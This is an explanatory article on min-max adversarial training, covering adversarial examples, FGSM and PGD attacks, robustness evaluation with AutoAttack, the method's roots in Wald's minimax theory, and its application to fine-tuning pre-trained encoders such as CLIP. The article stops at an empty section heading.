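# Min-max adversarial training and its use in fine-tuning pre-trained models

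## Adversarial examples and pre-trained encoders

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs that are meant to cause errors. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change that raises the model's error the most, and the model then learns from the changed example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a maximisation over changes to the input inside a minimisation over the model's weights, which is why it is called min-max training. Researchers first developed the method on image classifiers that started from random weights. Many image and language systems now start from a model that someone else has already trained on a very large dataset, and adversarial training from that starting point is called adversarial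 fine-tuning.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class. For an image, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ depend on $x$ and on the weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

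Training also needs a number for how wrong a prediction is. In classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in a set changes while the others stay fixed. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping the example fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. Each entry gives the effect on the loss of slightly increasing one pixel value. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

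For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an input gradient equivalent to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

A step along the gradient raises the wrong classes' scores relative to the correct one's, with the most weight on the wrong classes that have the highest probabilities. When the correct class's probability $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, every coefficient is close to zero, and a computer may round the whole gradient to zero even though a harmful change lies close by. An attack that relies on this gradient then fails to find that change, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

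### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took correctly classified images, picked a wrong class, and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and altered the prediction. The altered inputs are the adversarial examples, and the change is the perturbation, written $\delta$.

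Adversarial examples came as a surprise because networks tolerate a good deal of random noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and their results indicate that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. Perturbations made for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

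*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why small perturbations can have a large effect. The model's score, $w^\top x$, is the sum of each input value times its weight, so adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. An attacker who may change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$ increases the score most by adding $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. With $n$ input values and weights of average magnitude $m$, this increases the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Because the increase grows with $n$, the same limit on each pixel allows a larger change in score for a larger image.

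A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each number a weight of magnitude $m$, and an attacker may move each number by 1/255 of its range. The attacker can then shift the model's score by about $590m$, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about $1.5m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances to be vulnerable in the same way. Their evidence was that a single step along the sign of the input gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), reliably produced errors in a wide variety of models. In their best-known picture, the step for each pixel value matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the label as "panda" before the change and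 "gibbon" after it.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm defines "small" by turning a list of changes into a single number that measures their overall size. Nearly all work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

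Take an image of three grey pixels and two perturbations:

| Perturbation | $\ell_\infty$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 2)/255 | 2/255 | $\sqrt{4+1+4}/255 = 3/255$ |
| (3, 0, 0)/255 | 3/255 | 3/255 |

The perturbations are equally large by straight-line distance, but only (2, −1, 2)/255 satisfies a rule that no pixel may move by more than 2/255. The epsilon ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the ball for three pixels is a cube.

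Perturbation radii are often written as fractions of 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A radius of 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm lets the attacker change every value in the image at once by up to 4 levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104. A radius of 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations at 2/255 as completely imperceptible and says that a user who paid close attention could notice them at 4/255. Work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly uses 4/255, while work on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, commonly uses 8/255.

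Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 150,528 values of the larger image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6, because $\ell_2$ combines the changes to all values, while $\ell_\infty$ measures only the largest change.

### Encoders, heads and fine-tuning

Pre-training means training a model on a broad task, often only as a means to an end, before adapting it to the intended task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. This task needs no human labels, so the model can train on enormous amounts of text, and what it learns helps with other tasks.

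It helps to think of a pre-trained model as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called the embedding, which ideally keeps the relevant information about the input and drops the rest. The head is a small layer, usually linear, that turns the embedding into class scores. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses the notation $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$ for a model with a single output, where $g_B$ is the encoder with weights $B$ and $v$ is the head. To adapt the model to a new task, practitioners keep the encoder and replace whatever was on top of it with a new head.

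There are two standard ways to train a pre-trained encoder with a head attached. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only the head. Full fine-tuning updates the head and all of the encoder's weights, starting from their pre-trained values. It minimises the same loss as training from scratch and differs only in its starting point, but that starting point matters a lot. Kumar and colleagues cite a rise in accuracy from 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10 when a standard network starts from pre-trained weights.

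Full fine-tuning usually fits the new task a little better than linear probing, but it also changes the embedding, which can reduce accuracy on data that differ from the training set. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods across ten such shifts in the data. On data like the training set, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

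### Classifying images with CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, can work without a trained head. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings have the same length so that they can be compared. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

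In each training step, the two encoders process a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ matching pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image should be more similar to its own caption than to any of the other 32,767.

To classify an image, a user writes one short text per class, for instance "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and runs each through the text encoder. The image encoder embeds the picture. The prediction is the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

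$$\arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big),$$

with $\phi$ the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the text for class $k$. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model gets no training examples for the task. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. The text embeddings play the part of the head here. They are the weights of a linear classifier, except that they come from a description instead of from training, and changing the list of classes means only typing a new list.

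### One encoder, many systems

The split into encoder and head also changes what an attack can do. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses $\mathcal{E}$ for the encoder and $\mathcal{F}$ for whatever is built on it, so the complete system computes $\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{E}(x))$. Because the image reaches $\mathcal{F}$ only through the embedding, an attacker who can push $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$ far from $\mathcal{E}(x)$ corrupts the input to every $\mathcal{F}$ attached to that encoder, without needing to know what any of them is for. This need not change the final answer, since the head may ignore the direction in which the embedding moved. The same argument gives the defender a guarantee that if the embedding does not move at all, no system that receives the image only through that encoder can change its answer.

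The vulnerability of pre-trained encoders to adversarial examples matters more because a great many users rely on a few public encoders. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every model adapted from a shared one inherits its defects. CLIP is a clear example. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) list LLaVA, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 among the systems that join CLIP image encoders to large language models. They found that a single fixed perturbation, added to many different images, can disrupt a range of CLIP encoders and the systems built on them.

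Schlarmann and colleagues measured how well an attack on one model transfers to another. They used OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which both caption images and answer questions about them. The two contain different language models but the same frozen CLIP encoder. The researchers perturbed photographs by up to 4/255 to ruin OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same photographs to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Photographs perturbed to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Attacking LLaVA directly reduced its score to 3.1, so the transferred attack was weaker but still effective.

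Fine-tuning the encoder for a new task does not reliably protect it either. Lei and colleagues point to attacks that need neither the pre-training data nor the final task's data, and that still work after the user has tuned the model on local data.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each input within a stated epsilon ball. Nobody can check every point in the ball for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower the figure.

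How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can compute input gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this information and either queries the model and observes its outputs, or builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it transfers. A private system built on a public encoder falls between the two, because the attacker can download the encoder's weights but can't see the rest of the system. Most tests of defences assume a white-box attack, since a defence that relies on hiding details of the model fails once an attacker learns them.

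AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is the usual test of robustness. It runs four attacks with fixed settings so that poor tuning can't weaken the test. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the input gradient and projects the result back into the ball if it falls outside. One version maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss based on ratios of score differences, which avoids the vanishing gradient described above. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random changes and the model's output scores instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined robust accuracy is no higher than the accuracy under any single attack.

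A model's measured robustness can depend entirely on the choice of attack. Croce and Hein tested one published CIFAR-10 defence at 8/255 and got a robust accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy version of PGD, but 0.00% with AutoAttack. This was the largest gap of its kind in their results. Of 49 published models, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in their own papers, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, which is about right, since a later attack may succeed where its four attacks fail.

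Robust accuracy depends just as much on the radius. A model that Croce and Hein list as JEM-10 correctly classified 47.97% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, but only 9.92% at 8/255. A robust accuracy figure is therefore meaningless without the attack, the norm and the radius.

The choice of radius hardly matters for the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a widely used version of its image encoder with only the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% on clean images to 0.0% at 2/255, the radius at which they call the changes completely imperceptible. The encoder they had adversarially fine-tuned at 2/255 scored 46.1% at that radius and 16.6% at 4/255, though the full AutoAttack might lower those figures.

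## The min-max objective and where it came from

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the inputs as they are:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

No term here depends on how the model treats inputs close to the training examples, which is where adversarial examples lie. Adversarial training adds one operation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

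### Reading the formula

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Each input $x$ has a correct label $y$. The set $S$ holds the perturbations an attacker may use, usually an epsilon ball, and the label stays $y$ whatever the perturbation. With the weights $\theta$ held fixed, the inner maximisation finds the $\delta$ in $S$ that gives the highest loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over pairs $(x,y)$ from the data distribution $D$, in practice over a training set. The outer minimisation then picks the weights with the lowest average. Mądry and colleagues point out that the inner problem is attacking a given network, and the outer problem is training a network to withstand the attack. If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

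Because the maximum is inside the average, every example gets its own perturbation. If the maximum were outside, as in $\max_{\delta}\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$, the attacker would have to pick one perturbation for all images, like the single fixed pattern that disrupts many CLIP encoders. That attacker can never do more damage than one who tailors $\delta$ to each image, and often does much less. For example, a fixed perturbation changes all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount. If positive scores mean "cat" and negative scores mean "dog", a perturbation that pushes the cats' scores towards "dog" also pushes the dogs' scores further in the correct direction.

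The order of the minimum and the maximum matters too. In the objective, the attacker moves second and knows the weights. Suppose the loss were $(\theta-\delta)^2$, with both numbers between −1 and 1. If the learner chooses first, the best choice is $\theta=0$, and the attacker then picks $\delta=1$ or $\delta=-1$ for a loss of 1. If the attacker chooses first, the learner sets $\theta=\delta$ and the loss is 0.

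Letting the learner move second never raises the value, and von Neumann's minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) lists these conditions for a similar problem. The function must be convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's, and both players must choose from convex, compact sets. A neural network's loss is generally neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation. Even for a linear model, the logistic loss is convex in $\delta$, while the theorem requires it to be concave.

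In the min-max objective, the attacker chooses perturbations after the model's weights are set. Real attacks happen in the same order, since a company releases a model and attackers then study it. This order also explains why generating adversarial examples once and adding them to the training set is not enough. Those perturbations are fixed before retraining, and the retrained network has new weights with new weak points.

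### What a small value guarantees

With the cross-entropy loss, a low value of the objective limits how often any attack can succeed. A classifier can get an input wrong only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. So if the objective has the value $\rho$, perturbations in $S$ can make the classifier misclassify at most a fraction $\rho/0.69$ of examples. A value of 0.069 would leave at most 10% of examples open to attack. The formula appealed to Mądry and colleagues because it covers every allowed perturbation, whereas earlier defences targeted particular known attacks.

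The limit does not cover changes outside $S$, such as larger perturbations or a slight rotation of the image. It is also an average over $D$, so an attacker may be able to fool the model on a few particular inputs every time, and the limit does not apply to inputs from a different source.

The bigger practical problem is that the limit requires the true maximum, but training and testing use only the worst perturbation a search finds. The training loss can therefore be low either because the network is robust or because the search was poor.

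### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x$. The margin $m = y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. It falls as the margin grows, so the attacker maximises the loss by minimising the margin.

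As with the linear score earlier, the attacker does best by moving every input value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction its weight makes harmful. The worst perturbation and the margin it leaves are

$$\delta^* = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad y\,w^\top(x+\delta^*) = y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For this model a single FGSM step finds the exact worst case.

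Take $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $x=(1,0.5,0.2)$ and $y=+1$. The margin is $2-0.5+0.1=1.6$, and $\|w\|_1=3.5$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Worst perturbation | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.15 | 0.77 |

The prediction flips once $\varepsilon$ passes $1.6/3.5$, or about 0.46.

Putting the exact answer into the objective removes the maximum and leaves an ordinary minimisation:

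$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big)\big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form and compared it with $\ell_1$ weight decay, a standard method that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep the weights small. In the adversarial version the same quantity appears inside the loss, so its effect on the weights shrinks as predictions become confident. The effect is about 22% of its full strength at a worst-case margin of 1.25 and less than 1% at a margin of 5. On MNIST they got good results from adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.25$, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient a hundred times smaller left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

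In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) extended the formula to any norm. The margin falls by the radius times the dual norm of $w$, which for an $\ell_2$ ball is the $\ell_2$ norm of $w$, or 2.29 in the example. They also proved that the problem stays convex in $w$, so any local minimum is global, a guarantee that does not hold for deep networks.

Because $\|w\|_1$ sums over all the input values, a very accurate classifier can be fragile even if its weights are tiny. Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each equal to $0.02y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each value alone carries almost no information about the class, but a classifier that gives each one a weight of 0.01 has a margin with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it is right about 98% of the time. However, $\|w\|_1$ is 100, so an attacker who moves every value by 0.04,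 a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, can lower the margin by 4. The mean margin is then −2, and the classifier is right about 2% of the time.

Adversarial training at that radius would not fix this classifier. Each value contributes 0.02 per unit of weight and the attacker subtracts 0.04, so the best weights are all zero. With those weights, the model avoids confident mistakes but loses its 98% clean accuracy. Real images contain both strong and weak hints, and how much accuracy a robust model has to give up depends partly on how much of the useful information comes from the weak ones.

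Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unperturbed images and 99% with the worst perturbation at $\varepsilon=0.25$.

### Minimax before neural networks

Minimising the worst case is a much older idea than deep learning. The statistician Abraham Wald brought it into statistical decision theory in 1939. According to *Abraham Wald*, a biography in the MacTutor online archive of the history of mathematics, his paper that year defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, and treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem. According to the same biography, opinions differ on how much Wald owed to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann.

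*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) defined the risk of a rule as its expected loss plus the expected cost of gathering the data. A rule is minimax if its highest risk, over all the distributions the data might come from, is no higher than that of any other rule. Wald thought a minimax rule was a reasonable choice when the experimenter doesn't know how probable each distribution is.

The attacker in adversarial training, who perturbs one input at a time, is a special case of Wald's opponent, who picks a whole distribution. The attacker can turn $D$ into many other distributions by moving each input by up to $\varepsilon$. The value of the min-max objective is the highest expected loss among them.

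Robust optimisation later applied worst-case reasoning to problems with imprecise data. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, explain that the best solution for the recorded data may perform badly or break a constraint if those data change slightly. The remedy is to specify an uncertainty set of possible data and choose the solution that minimises the worst-case objective value over that set.

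For linear regression this already looks a lot like adversarial training. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, give a version that, without the intercept, is

$$\min_{\beta}\,\max_{\Delta\in U}\; g\big(y-(X+\Delta)\beta\big),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $\beta$ holds the coefficients, $\Delta$ is the perturbation and $g$ measures the size of the errors. If $g$ is the $\ell_2$ norm and the overall size of $\Delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $\gamma$, the worst case equals $\|y-X\beta\|_2+\gamma\|\beta\|_2$. That is a form of ridge regression, which statisticians use to keep coefficients small. As in the logistic example, protection against perturbed inputs turns into a penalty on the weights. One difference is that all the rows here share a single limit, while adversarial training gives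 each example its own.

### From adversarial examples to adversarial training

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest harmful perturbation, without setting a fixed radius. They also tried mixing a pool of the resulting adversarial examples into the ordinary training data, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

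These are errors on clean digits, and the experiment was more about accuracy than security. The improvement appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer. Their optimiser needed a lot of computation, which made extensive experiments difficult.

FGSM avoids most of that computation because it needs only one gradient per example, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every training step. They weighted the losses on the clean and perturbed inputs equally, and described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error against an adversary. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.25$, their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

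A control network trained with random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel still had an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples, so the benefit came from searching for harmful directions rather than from adding noise. The main weakness of the result is that the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

In November 2015, two groups put the min-max problem at the centre of training. Huang and colleagues dropped the clean half of the loss and wrote

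$$\min_{g}\sum_i\max_{\|r^{(i)}\|\le c}\ell\big(g(x_i+r^{(i)}),y_i\big),$$

with a separate perturbation $r^{(i)}$ for each example and a free choice of loss and norm. They credit Goodfellow and colleagues with having discussed the min-max form before them, mainly as a regulariser (a way to improve accuracy on new data) for logistic regression.

Their gains over the earlier method were modest. On MNIST, with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5, an ordinary small network had 7.4% accuracy under the strongest of their three attacks. A network trained by Goodfellow's method had 83.6%, and one trained by theirs had 86.2%. All three attacks rely on a single linear approximation of the network, so a multi-step attack could well have lowered these figures.

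Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing a hidden representation instead of the input during training, which gave only 64.6%. They observed that a small perturbation of the input grew much larger by the time it reached the representation, and they left this problem open. Later work on robust encoders had to deal with the same problem.

Shaham and colleagues derived the min-max objective from robust optimisation, using a ball around each training example as the uncertainty set. Their algorithm takes one step on the inputs to raise the loss, then one step on the weights to lower it. They expected this to double the training time. They tried $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls. With an $\ell_1$ ball, the worst-case step changes only one pixel, which was enough to cause an error for some digits.

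Training with the $\ell_\infty$ ball worked best. On MNIST, the retrained network correctly classified 79.96% of 1,203 adversarial examples that the original network had misclassified, and clean accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 65.01% of such examples, and clean accuracy rose from 90.79% to 91.36%.

Those adversarial examples targeted the original networks, so the results don't show that robustness comes without a trade-off. Shaham and colleagues used only FGSM for new attacks on the retrained networks. Mądry and colleagues later objected that FGSM alone is not a reliable test, pointing to a reported accuracy of 70% at a radius of 0.7. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius above 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

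### What Mądry and colleagues added

The formula already existed by 2017, and Mądry and colleagues themselves traced it back to Wald. Their contribution was to solve the inner maximisation more thoroughly, by training and testing with PGD instead of a one-step attack. They gave evidence that PGD finds perturbations about as harmful as any that a gradient-based attack is likely to find. They also argued that the objective defines what security should mean for a classifier, whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as a regulariser.

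With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy under white-box attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, weaker setting | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest setting | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

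The same MNIST architecture with ordinary training reached 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM, so the improvement was large. MNIST is a favourable case, though, because its pixels are almost all black or white and a change of 0.3 can't turn one into the other.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. The network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training, whereas the 2015 results had shown small gains. The same network had 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, and the gap between this and the PGD-20 result is a good reason to distrust the earlier one-step results.

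### Current records

The leaderboard RobustBench tracks what has happened since. It scores models with AutoAttack, and also accepts results from attacks that researchers design for a particular model, because it aims to show the best known robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024. The highest robust accuracies were:

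| Dataset and radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean robust accuracy of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

Both records come from networks that were modified after adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an extra operation into adversarially trained networks before every activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. For each channel of features, the operation blocks variation within a set number of standard deviations of the channel's average over the training set. Small changes near the average, including those an attacker causes, therefore never reach the next layer.

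The CIFAR-10 record probably builds on Bartoldson's very large adversarially trained network, which has the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that network first on the leaderboard.

The exact figures may overstate the network's robustness. Where the extra operation blocks variation, the network's output is flat and its gradient vanishes, which can hinder attacks that follow gradients. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, partly checks for this problem, but an attack designed around the operation might still lower the scores.

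The record-holding robust models also have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary models. Bunzel puts the gap at 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points on ImageNet. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the average robust model on the leaderboard was 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

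*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) has since reported a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 76.63% at 8/255, for a network that uses randomness and no adversarial training. The previous best for randomised defences under the same test was 71.29%. That test is a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, in which the attacker averages over 20 random draws. The 75.28% record comes from a different test, so comparing it with the 76.63% result doesn't establish which model is more robust.

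## The inner maximisation and how it is computed

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training has to search for a harmful perturbation to every image in every batch. A thorough search makes training several times slower, but without one the network remains vulnerable to stronger attacks.

### One step: FGSM

Hold the weights fixed and write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient. For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear:

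$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i.$$

Only the sum depends on $\delta$. As with the linear classifier, an attacker confined to the $\ell_\infty$ ball makes it largest by giving every $\delta_i$ its full size and the same sign as $g_i$. That gives FGSM:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted increase in loss} = \varepsilon\|g\|_1.$$

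Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.002, measured in loss per pixel level. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 levels, the perturbation is (8, −8, 8) and the predicted increase in loss is 8 × 0.042, or about 0.34. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is fifteen times smaller, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. An $\ell_2$ ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the best step is proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$.

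As Mądry and colleagues point out, training on FGSM examples amounts to solving the min-max problem with this linear approximation in place of the true loss. But in a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so the loss might rise over the first three levels in the FGSM direction and then fall below its starting value by the eighth.

### Several steps: PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball it works like this:

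1. Draw each $\delta_i$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient at $x+\delta$ and add $\alpha$ times its sign to $\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Project onto the ball by cutting any $\delta_i$ beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ back to that limit.
4. Clip $x+\delta$ to the valid pixel range, 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $k$ steps in total.

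In this example, a pixel has value 100, the radius is 8, the step size is 2, and the random start lowers the pixel to 97. The gradient signs below are invented.

| Step | Gradient sign | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | + | 101 | 101 |
| 3 | + | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 6 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 7 | − | 106 | 106 |

FGSM would have moved this pixel straight to 108. The sign can change at step 7 because all the other pixels have also moved, which changes how the network responds to this one. Clipping only matters near the ends of the range. A pixel that starts at 250 could reach 258 under the projection alone, but clipping limits it to 255.

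Seven steps of 2 levels cover 14 levels, nearly the full width of the 16-level interval, so the loop can reach almost any point in the interval wherever it starts. The same loop works for any loss that has a gradient with respect to the input, including the distance between two embeddings.

### How close PGD comes to the maximum

PGD climbs to a local maximum, a point where no small move raises the loss. A different random start could lead to a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images, for both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

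The runs found different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were close to perpendicular. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss seems to have a great many separate peaks of similar height.

Training can therefore use a single run from one starting point, which does about as well as the best of many. The loss also levelled off after a few steps.

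These runs are weaker evidence about the true maximum. If a higher peak attracted 3 in every 100,000 random starts, 100,000 runs would miss it only about 5% of the time, so any higher peak on those images probably attracts a smaller share. But a ball in thousands of dimensions can contain peaks that almost no random start reaches, and Mądry and colleagues say that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. They conjecture merely that attacks using only gradients won't find significantly better maxima.

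All the runs also share PGD's weaknesses. If the gradient vanishes, every run stalls and the final losses are all similarly low. This is one way a defence can look strong under PGD but fail completely under AutoAttack.

### What the search costs

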